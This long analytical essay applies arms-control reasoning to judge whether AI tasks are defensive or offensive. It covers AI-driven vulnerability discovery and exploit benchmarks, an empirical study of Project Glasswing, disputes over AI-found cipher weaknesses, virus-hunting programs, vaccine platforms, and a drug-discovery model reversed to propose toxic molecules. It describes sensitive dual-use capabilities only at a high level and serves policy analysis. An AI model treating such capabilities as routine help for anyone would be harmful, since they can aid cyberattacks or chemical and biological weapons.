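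Countries that accept these rules do not have to decide whether a germ or a chemical is offensive. A laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but an army may not keep shells full of it. Waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, which was also the first major poison gas of the First World War. The rules depend on intention, as English law does for a cricket bat, but they also consider quantity. Inspectors can check whether a warehouse holds far more of a chemical than any peaceful project would need, even though they cannot see a government's intentions.

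Quantity is much better evidence of purpose for chemicals than for germs, because a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one within days. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet Union, which had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the weapons program only in 1992. The convention has no inspection system, and talks on creating one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

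The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. But in 2020 the organisation's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine and the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after Syria joined the convention. Inspectors could not have required Syria to give up all its chlorine, because the convention allows chlorine for peaceful uses.

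### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compared the arms control record of twenty-four technologies that countries have used to arm themselves. They note that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. They instead look at distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

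If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, other countries need closer inspection to detect cheating. But close inspection reveals too much when the technology is in use everywhere, because someone checking a shipyard for forbidden warships will also see the other ships there.

Agreements were easiest to reach on weapons that are distinctive and have few other uses, such as long-range ballistic missiles. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but their uses are fairly narrow, so countries could accept intrusive inspections. Warships and military aircraft rely on widespread technologies but are easy to recognize, so countries could check them from a distance or with limited access. Countries failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that was both widespread and hard to distinguish, including drones, cyber weapons and space systems. For example,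 a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies themselves from case studies, and they acknowledge that politics also affects the result. They separate military from civilian uses, whereas Geneva tried to separate offensive from defensive weapons. These distinctions differ because a civilian can attack a computer network while an army defends one. In both cases, though, an observer has to infer a purpose from things that look alike.

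### What carries over to AI tasks

The gun experts' method carries over well to AI. People from rival companies may never agree on whether searching for vulnerabilities is offensive, but they could agree on whether a given report would let a competent attacker into a fully updated hospital server. The bias at Geneva also carries over, because a company that sells a security model has as much reason to call it defensive as Britain had to call its battleships defensive. This is another reason to use the independent evaluators that Nielsen recommends.

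The purpose-and-quantity rule applies partly to AI tasks. A hospital has good reason to ask an AI system to list the weak points in its own network, but no protective reason to ask for working exploits against thousands of strangers' servers. The scale of the second request is evidence of its purpose, much as a warehouse of nerve agent would be. But scale doesn't indicate purpose when a single result can do great harm, as one report of a PHP flaw can.

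Conversion is also much easier with AI. The Geneva experts thought turning tractors into tanks would take weeks and a supply of steel plate, but a person can often redirect a general AI model by typing a different request.

AI tasks differ from weapons most in how hard they are to inspect. A battleship lasts for decades, so inspectors can measure it and come back the following year. An AI task may last minutes and leave only an answer on somebody's screen and a log on a company's servers. If the person ran an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no log that anyone else can see. Destruction is also harder to verify, because inspectors can watch a stock of nerve agent burn but cannot confirm that someone has deleted the last copy of a file.

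Where logs do exist, reading them creates the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The log of a hospital's security scan lists the hospital's unrepaired flaws, so an outside inspector who reads it learns what an attacker would most want to know. The company running the model already has that log and can see each request and answer while the task is under way. Governments in 1932 could count their neighbors' ships but had no comparable view of their naval planning.

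## Searching for flaws in software and ciphers

During most of a search for software flaws, an AI company's log looks the same whether the user works for the software's maker or for a gang that wants to break in. To tell the two kinds of user apart, the company has to know at which step their behavior starts to differ.

### From reading the code to repairing it

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026, can do the first part of the work with little human help. Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that a user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model reads the code, picks out places where the program might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

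Testing is essential because models that read code without running it are poor at detecting flaws, according to research that Mosk cites. Some flaws are easy to test for. A program that writes past the end of the memory set aside for it will often crash, so a model can check a guess with almost no effort. But a website that never checks whether a visitor is allowed to open a file runs normally, so only someone who understands how the site should behave will notice the problem.

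Attackers have to test their guesses too. Preventing a model from running code would make it less useful to criminals, but also to the people who repair the software.

| Step | Security team checking its own product | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Reads it | Does the same, if the program is available |
| Form a hypothesis | Picks out places where the program might fail | Does the same |
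| Confirm the fault | Runs the program to see whether it fails | Does the same |
| Build an exploit | Sometimes, to learn how serious the fault is | Needs one to break in |
| Report the fault | Tells the people who can repair it | Keeps it secret or sells it |
| Repair it | Writes a patch and sends it to users | Studies the patch and attacks users who have not installed it |

The clearest difference between defensive and offensive searches is whether the finder reports the flaw. A researcher outside the company can report it directly, through a coordinating organization, or through a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports. Researchers commonly give the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a repair before details become public. Building an exploit is a weaker sign of bad intent because it can also serve defence. The PHP repair, for example, became urgent only after researchers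 showed how much damage the flaw could do.

Once the company publishes the flaw, attackers can read about it too. A 2012 study that Mosk cites found that attacks using a flaw can then increase by several orders of magnitude.

Because the first three steps are the same for everybody, a judge should ask whether the searcher can repair the flaw or reach someone who will. Apple can easily show that it can when it searches its own browser, but someone who scans strangers' servers with no plan to tell the owners cannot, even if the log contains no exploit.

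### An ability that came with better programming

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities. Mosk reports the company's account that the ability emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working on its own.

General gains of this kind were well under way before the model appeared. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best systems solved almost none at the beginning of 2024 and over 60 percent by the autumn of 2025, according to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). These problems are ordinary repair jobs, in which a programmer has to work out why software misbehaves. Making software misbehave takes much the same understanding, so a developer cannot expect to make a model excellent at programming but useless for hacking just by leaving hacking out of its training.

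The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body independent of model developers, tested how well Mythos Preview could attack computer systems. The model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. A year earlier, no model could solve any at that level. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged 16. The practice networks had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against a company whose staff watch for intruders.

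The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's counterpart, uses a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to develop working exploits in a controlled environment. The score is the share of attack goals the model achieves. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's strongest public model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4.

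The leading models rank in the same order on ExploitGym, an academic test built from 898 real vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120, so even the strongest model failed to turn most known flaws into attacks. A long list of confirmed flaws is therefore less dangerous than it looks, and writing an exploit, the point where many defenders could stop, takes additional skill.

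None of these tests measures how well models repair flaws. They also date from the spring and summer of 2026, and the ranking of models changes within months. The AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, defenders who get a strong model first can count on a head start of only months.

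### What happened when defenders got the model first

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, received Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May. Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese-controlled companies, and independent researchers did not get the model either.

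Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used this unequal access as a natural experiment. The study compares the thirteen firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, half a year on each side of the launch. The Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and never had access. Other companies were less suitable for a long comparison because Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations on June 2 without naming them.

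The main calculation is a difference-in-differences estimate, which asks how much more one group changed than the other:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities that a firm published in a month. Access equals one in months when the firm had the model and zero otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect removes changes that affected all firms at once. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access published roughly 120 percent more vulnerabilities than they otherwise would have. They had averaged 29 each per month, so the increase was about 36. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing.

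Mosk checked the assumption in several ways. Analyzing the data as if the launch had happened one year earlier showed no effect, and leaving out any one of the thirteen firms did not change the result much. Mosk also found no sign in the data that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the launch, which would have made Chinese firms publish less for reasons unrelated to AI.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent and barely statistically significant. That comparison had to end in May, before the program expanded, and the largest increases came later. Even so, the doubling is best read as an advantage over Chinese firms using Chinese AI, not over every competitor.

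The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm each month to finding 32. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited flaws in 2024. Those outsiders did not have Mythos Preview, so better public models or the publicity may have encouraged them. The rise in internal finds is therefore the best evidence that the model itself made a difference.

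The number of high-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that cause crashes. The firms did not seem to be clearing out old reports, since the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

Mosk found no slowdown in repairs among the flaws that became public, though a flood of findings could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records the dates of each report and repair, and by that measure Glasswing firms were as quick as before. Linux distributors still shipped repairs in a median of one day. However, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still unpublished. The thirteen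 firms together published only about 470 additional flaws a month, so a large backlog that the study could not measure may have been awaiting repair.

### Did attacks fall?

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers were already using when the company published them, fell by about 70 percent, or by about 60 percent relative to the large companies outside China.

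The share fell because the firms published more vulnerabilities, not because attackers exploited fewer. Both before and after the launch, the thirteen firms published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. If a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two of them, the share is 2 percent. If it then publishes 220 and attackers still use two, the share drops below 1 percent, but its customers suffer just as many attacks.

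Adding many flaws found by scanning to the list also reduces the zero-day share almost automatically, because companies often discover a zero-day by noticing an attack, whereas a model that scans code finds flaws without any attack having happened. Mosk warns that with only thirteen firms the statistics may look more precise than they are, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

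The comparison with China is also weak on this point. Security firms find the first evidence of attacks on Chinese products, many of them home routers and cameras, a median of 175 days after a vulnerability is published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Only eight Chinese vulnerabilities in the study's main window had been exploited within three months, so there is very little to compare.

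It is still encouraging that attacks did not double when the number of published flaws did. Public exploit code increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of flaws published, and researchers who publish demonstrations wrote much of it. Attackers had more flaws and more ready-made code to choose from, but did not noticeably use more of them. The counts are small enough that a moderate rise or fall could have gone undetected.

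Real prevention would eventually reduce the number of zero-days, because defenders would remove flaws before attackers found them. Mosk thinks any such effect would appear late, since the zero-days attackers used from April to September had largely been developed before the launch.

The study has three main limits. Anthropic chose the firms, which included some of the world's largest software makers, so their results may not carry over to a small company. Mosk could count only flaws that somebody disclosed, not those that remained or that firms had found and kept quiet. The data also do not show whether users installed the patches, which protect them only once installed. Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch, which suggests how much this could matter.

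Independent researchers may have spread some of the benefit to other software. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers and teams and found that, after the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They seem to have moved to software where they weren't competing with a better-equipped team.

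Glasswing is good evidence that searching for flaws can be defensive under the right conditions, but it does not show that the skill helps defenders more than attackers. The model that helped these firms could also take over a practice network from start to finish. Its users were defenders because Anthropic selected organizations that maintained the software being searched and could repair it.

### Attackers and the value of a rumor

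In the autumn of 2026, Google reported that an AI system had, on its own, turned vulnerabilities into working attacks against real targets (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Google's threat intelligence group saw criminals and the well-resourced hacking groups that often work for governments using generative AI more. Some use frameworks in which several AI agents work together to get through the stages of an intrusion faster.

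According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, Google concluded that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. Maintainers who get to such a flaw first remove a greater danger, but attackers who get a leaked report of it can also do more harm.

Google's account of AI in real attacks is compatible with the Glasswing results. Mosk counted attacks on newly published flaws in thirteen firms' products, but attackers may be using AI mainly against other companies, or against old flaws in unpatched systems.

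A discovery by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, is more troubling for defenders. Schneier recounted how Madhavapeddy's AI agents found an exploit just from knowing roughly what the problem was about. A rumor is so useful because a large program has many places where something could go wrong. Somebody who knows which part to look at can skip most of the laborious reading and guessing and go almost straight to testing.

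Open-source projects usually handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which a few trusted people prepare the repair before anyone else hears about the flaw. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Schneier, pointed out that such rapid discovery appears incompatible with existing embargoes. An embargo can keep the report secret, but preventing any hint from escaping is much harder. If rumors about the PHP flaws had started in the first week of the repair instead of near the end, attackers with good AI agents might have had two months to exploit the flaws.

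According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the remedies Madhavapeddy proposed include writing security fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and filtering out attacks on the network while users wait for a patch. The reader adds that Madhavapeddy was using public models and asked for access to Project Glasswing because small open-source teams did not have the strongest models. Attackers can also use public models, so withholding Mythos Preview from them would not have stopped them from following up on a rumor.

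The intruder in the table had to go through every step, but one who hears a rumor of the search can start from the defender's work. A search for flaws can therefore help attackers before the report is finished. Whoever judges the task should ask who will know it is under way, as well as who will receive the result.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

AI can also search for flaws in ciphers, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret. Much of the internet relies on two families of ciphers, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Each depends on a problem that is easy to set and, as far as anyone has publicly shown, extremely hard to solve. In RSA, an eavesdropper would need to find the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together.

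The steps for ciphers resemble those for software. A researcher studies the cipher's design, which is usually public, looks for a mathematical shortcut, and confirms it with a proof or by breaking a small version. The researcher can then report the weakness to people who can act on it. The two tasks differ most in how the flaw is repaired.

In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

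A weakness in a cipher's mathematics can't be patched, so people have to replace the cipher everywhere they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. If the companies that found the weaknesses need months, a hospital or a water utility may need much longer. Replacing the cipher also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that breaks codes and advises on protecting them, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes that warning, along with British officials who agreed that there was no immediate threat.

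A published software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch, but a published weakness in a cipher could remain useful for years, even against people who have switched to a better cipher.

### The dispute over cryptography research

VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies had been talking to the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal it.

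VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cited two anonymous sources who said all three had paused. One said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

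On December 2 the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting ciphers in current use, but gave no technical details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume the discoveries concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

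The public warning shows how hard it is to inform defenders without also informing attackers. People will not replace working ciphers unless somebody tells them there is a reason. But Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that knowing a weakness exists, and roughly where, could help a rival laboratory decide what to look for. This comparison may exaggerate the danger, because finding a shortcut in mathematics is probably harder than finding a bug from a rumor. Anthropic and OpenAI were evidently careful, withholding their methods and even the exact timing of their discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

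The NSA was considering going further. According to sources cited by Geo News, its draft rules would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. It was unclear how widely the rules would apply or whether they would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the government's right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would freely do the research.

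Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who shared the 2012 Turing Award for foundational work on cryptography, had set out a middle position the day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favors close coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that they sometimes need to delay disclosure while people prepare. But careful disclosure is different from slower discovery, because people trust a cipher when many experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Fewer attempts would give everybody less reason to trust the ciphers they use. We also can't assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

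Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement and argued, much as she did, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The companies and Goldwasser all have interests here, since the companies want to keep doing research and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The NSA would also gain from knowing about weaknesses that other governments have not yet found.

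Much of the disagreement depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discoveries. Geo News reports that some estimates put a Chinese laboratory about three months behind. If they are right, a two-month pause uses up most of the time American defenders had to prepare. If rivals are much further behind, or would get there mainly by stealing the work, the pause looks more sensible. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others could too, though both had unreleased models that few rivals could match.

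The NSA's request for a first look raises a different problem, because part of the agency's job is to read other people's messages. A company can be fairly sure that PHP's maintainers want to fix the flaws it reports to them. But if it reports a weak cipher to the NSA, the report reaches both the people who protect American systems and people who might prefer that foreign governments keep using the cipher. The agency's public call to replace weak ciphers is some evidence that it did not want to keep this discovery to itself, but it may treat the next one differently.

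Anthropic did publish other AI-assisted cryptography research on November 30, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the leading post-quantum ciphers. The findings included a new quantum attack on certain lattices. Goldwasser judged that it would take astronomically large quantum computers to threaten systems in use today, and that the work did not improve known attacks by ordinary computers. Publishing it therefore let cryptographers check the findings with almost no benefit to criminals. The discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld, by contrast, concern ciphers that people still rely on every day.

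## Tracking pathogens and designing medical countermeasures

Publishing a weakness in a cipher at least gives people a reason to replace it. If researchers publish that a virus in wild animals could start a pandemic, people can't replace their immune systems, and a vaccine may take a year or more. Judging an AI task in biology therefore requires considering what responders could do with the result, and how soon, as well as what attackers could do with it.

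Whether a task is defensive in itself depends on the kind of work. "Surveillance" covers both watching for outbreaks among people and searching for unknown viruses in animals, and these give very different results.

### Watching for outbreaks

Infected people shed traces of many viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered an extra vaccine dose to every child aged one to nine in the city, although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis. In clinical sequencing, laboratories read the genetic material of pathogens in patients' samples and compare the results across hospitals, which shows how a disease is spreading and changing.

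Sewage contains genetic traces of thousands of harmless organisms, and AI can help sort them by setting aside what it recognizes and flagging anything unfamiliar that becomes more common from week to week. Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a congressional subcommittee in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* that sequencing enough samples this way could reliably detect any fast-growing biological threat, including one nobody had thought to look for.

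An attacker learns little from an alert that a pathogen has been detected, since whoever released the pathogen already knows about it. A complete map of the monitoring sites would be more useful to an attacker, because it would show which places nobody monitors. But a health agency can keep parts of the map private and still act on every alert.

The genome of a new pathogen is more sensitive. Tests and vaccines depend on it, and according to Esvelt, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days. A genome might also help someone make a copy of the virus, so publishing it before any outbreak could be reckless, but a copy adds almost no danger once the virus is spreading around the world. Esvelt, who wants much tighter control of dangerous pathogens in general, recommended that the United States lift its special restrictions on a pathogen as soon as scientists confirm that it is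 actively spreading.

Results can also hurt the people who report them. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly warned the world about the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and many governments responded by banning travel from the region. Nobody used the data as a weapon, but the bans gave the next country to find a variant a reason to delay reporting it.

### The dispute over DEEP VZN

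Researchers estimate that 75 percent of emerging infectious diseases come from animals. Some scientists therefore collect samples from wildlife, identify the viruses in them, and study whether any could infect people.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded this work through its PREDICT program from 2009 to 2020. PREDICT identified 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new to science, according to *Virus Field Research* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. In October 2021 USAID launched a successor, DEEP VZN, with a budget of $125 million and a plan to collect and study over 800,000 samples. Washington State University led the project. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that the project was also meant to train people in 12 countries to handle viruses safely and develop ways to avoid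 pandemics.

Supporters argued that it is important to know which animal viruses pose the greatest risk because so many could jump to people. PA Times' *Funding for Key Public Health Surveillance Programs Must Continue* reports both this argument and the critics' view that the money would do more good monitoring viruses in people.

GAO found some practical benefits from earlier field research. In Bangladesh, where bats can contaminate the palm sap that people collect for food, researchers designed bamboo screens to keep the bats out. In 2016 a team that included federally funded researchers warned that bat viruses related to SARS could cause another outbreak. Experts told GAO that research during the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 had contributed to the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines.

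These examples only partly support searching for unknown viruses. The vaccine work drew on a virus that was already making people ill, and the screens protected people from a known disease. The 2016 warning was a real prediction, but it was about a group of viruses, and the pandemic happened anyway. Experts told GAO that nobody has shown that field research prevents pandemics, and that nobody could, because there is no way to observe what would have happened without the research. The missing proof therefore doesn't count heavily against it.

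Esvelt objects to virus hunting because it ranks viruses by danger. Nature contains millions of viruses, and he thinks probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic, so someone trying to start one would almost certainly pick the wrong virus. But he estimates that thousands of trained people could produce most known viruses from published information, and a credible list of the dangerous ones would remove their main obstacle. He compares the experiments that confirm a virus's danger to nuclear tests, because people take a weapon seriously only once someone has shown that it would work.

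He also expects responders to gain little from the list. If designing a vaccine takes two days, knowing the virus in advance saves almost no time. Researchers cannot run an ordinary trial of a vaccine against a virus that nobody has caught. With so many candidates, they would also probably prepare for the wrong one. Searching for these viruses also takes money from early warning.

Defenders often justify searching for flaws in software and ciphers by saying that somebody else will find them anyway. Esvelt argues that this is not true of pandemic viruses. Leading scientists had already spent well over $100 million without finding a truly credible threat, and extremist groups have far less skill and money. Large countries have little use for a weapon that would also kill their own people. If the United States and its allies didn't identify these viruses, he thought, probably nobody else would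 for some years.

Parts of this argument are open to challenge. Esvelt's estimate of the number of capable people depends on an assumption about what share of biology graduates have the necessary skills. Designing a vaccine is also quicker than testing it. Moderna needed most of 2020 to test its vaccine and win authorization, and preparation could shorten that stage. But scientists can prepare by studying one well-known member of each virus family, as American health agencies have planned to do, without finding out which unknown virus is the most dangerous. Overall, Esvelt has the stronger case on ranking viruses, though not on wildlife research in general.

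Esvelt estimated that the experiments he wanted to stop made up less than 1 percent of virology. He proposed moving their funding to early warning and continuing work that reduces contact between people and infected animals. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he recommended delaying the development of pandemic agents while building systems that could detect them and prevent nearly all infections.

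Officials also worried about accidents. According to BMJ Group's 2023 account of journalist David Willman's investigation, two senior White House biosecurity officials privately advised USAID in December 2021 to shut the project down. Skeptics feared it could accidentally start a pandemic. Agency officials told GAO they knew of no infections from virus field research in the previous ten years. In 2012, though, a wildlife biologist who had used protective equipment inconsistently fell ill with a new virus after handling bats and rodents, and scientists concluded that bats were the likely source.

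USAID decided in June 2023 to end DEEP VZN, before any fieldwork began and after allocating about 10 percent of the money. It told GAO that studying new viruses before they reach people did not fit current global health priorities, and it told the BMJ that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming." USAID did not mention Esvelt's concern about blueprints for weapons in either statement. It also told The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, that the decision was no reflection on the university's performance.

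CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* describes a 2026 GAO report, which found that risky experiments had advanced scientific understanding but that experts disagreed about their practical benefits.

| Kind of work | Result | Use to responders | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring wastewater | Where a pathogen is spreading | High, because they can act at once | Low, apart from showing which places nobody monitors |
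| Sequencing patients' samples | The genome of a pathogen that has already reached people | High, because tests and vaccines need it | Low once the pathogen is widespread, higher if the outbreak is small and contained |
| Studying contact between people and animals | Which habits and places expose people to disease | Moderate to high, if people can change the habits | Low |
| Ranking unknown viruses by danger | A list of likely causes of a pandemic | Disputed | High, if the list is credible |

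AI could make the ranking harder to control. In 2021 Esvelt thought software could help predict whether a virus might infect people, but that only laboratory experiments could show whether it would cause a pandemic. Governments can refuse to fund those experiments. If a future model could reliably predict pandemic potential from public data, there would be no fieldwork or laboratory to regulate, and the model's answer would be the dangerous result. An AI task that only reads published genomes may therefore need more scrutiny than one that handles samples from sick patients.

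### Finished vaccines and their use in attack

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, test or piece of equipment that protects against a biological or chemical threat. Most disputes concern vaccines and drugs, since work on masks and air filters reveals little about any pathogen. For vaccines, it matters whether the task is to use an existing one, design a new one, or develop methods for making many of them.

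A finished vaccine is hard to use against anyone, but Nielsen describes two ways it could help an attacker. The attacker could withhold it from a group of people, or spread a disease after being vaccinated against it. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox while relying on their own immunity.

In the best-documented episode, in June 1763, the British gave visiting Delaware leaders two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital at Fort Pitt, in what is now Pittsburgh, which was under siege. A trader at the fort wrote in his journal that he hoped they would have the desired effect. Historians doubt that the gift did much, because smallpox was already present in the region. There was no vaccine until Edward Jenner tested the first one in 1796, but many of the colonists were immune because they had survived smallpox or a deliberate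 mild infection.

There is better historical evidence for the danger of withholding a vaccine, which doesn't require anyone to spread the disease. In 1832 the US Congress paid for the vaccination of Native Americans against smallpox. Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, instructed officials to send no surgeon farther up the Missouri than the Mandan, and preferably not even that far. In 1837 smallpox came up the river by steamboat and killed most of the Mandan.

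Armies have rarely found it easy to exploit immunity. Japanese forces spread disease in eastern China in 1942, and some of their own troops then advanced into the contaminated area. A captured Japanese soldier later said those troops suffered more than 10,000 casualties. But the American biological weapons program, which President Nixon ended in 1969, vaccinated its laboratory workers, so a vaccine can be part of an offensive program.

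Esvelt argues that large countries could expect to gain little from vaccinating their populations before launching an attack, because foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice and the attack would invite massive retaliation. This argument is weaker for a small group that needs only a few doses, though few such groups could develop and test a vaccine in secret.

Nielsen concludes that vaccines are on balance clearly defensive, with possible exceptions when a country develops them as part of a plan for biological warfare. Sandberg argues that if vaccines had come before long-range sea voyages, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas, but the Mandan case shows that the people at risk would also have had to receive them. Somebody judging a vaccine task should therefore look at who will get the doses. Under the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, it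 would be a warning sign if a country quietly immunized its soldiers against a germ that no other country is known to have.

### Designing a vaccine and building a platform

Designing a vaccine means choosing which part of a pathogen the immune system should learn to recognize and how to present it to the body. AI can suggest candidates and predict which are likely to work. A vaccine design is less useful to an attacker than the pathogen's genome, which the designer needs before starting. Defenders also gain less than one might expect, because trials and manufacturing take far longer than design. The greater risk comes from testing, if researchers create altered versions of a pathogen to see whether the vaccine would still protect people.

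A vaccine platform is a method that lets a manufacturer make vaccines against many diseases by changing one component. In *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz found that work on some platforms, but not others, could also help somebody engineer a pathogen.

Some vaccine platforms use a modified virus to carry the vaccine into the body. Sandbrink and Koblentz judged that research on these platforms has relatively high potential for misuse, for two reasons. People may already be immune to the carrier virus, so researchers look for ways around that immunity, and what they learn could apply to harmful viruses. The work also increases the number of people who know how to engineer viruses. Sandbrink and Koblentz saw relatively little potential for misuse in RNA vaccines, which deliver genetic instructions without a carrier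 virus. They recommended favoring RNA platforms, or at least choosing carriers that don't come from viruses that make people ill.

A virus-based vaccine and an RNA vaccine can protect the same patients from the same disease in the same hospital, yet developing the virus-based one spreads more dangerous skills. This is good evidence that a technology's own properties matter. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, the RNA platform is a substitute technology. Switching to it would have a limited effect, however, because more people work on carrier viruses for gene therapy than for vaccines, as Sandbrink and Koblentz noted.

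Governments do not always give misuse much weight when they choose between platforms. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began to wind down 22 RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. The decision moved money away from the platform that Sandbrink and Koblentz considered safest from misuse.

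### A drug model run in reverse

Predictive models are harder to classify than platforms because the same prediction can be used for opposite purposes. Bengio and colleagues cite a chemistry example in which researchers reversed a tool for making molecules less toxic. The example comes from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022). Urbina worked at a small American company that used AI to look for new drugs, and a Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons.

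The company's system proposed molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted usefulness as a drug and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours the system proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic.

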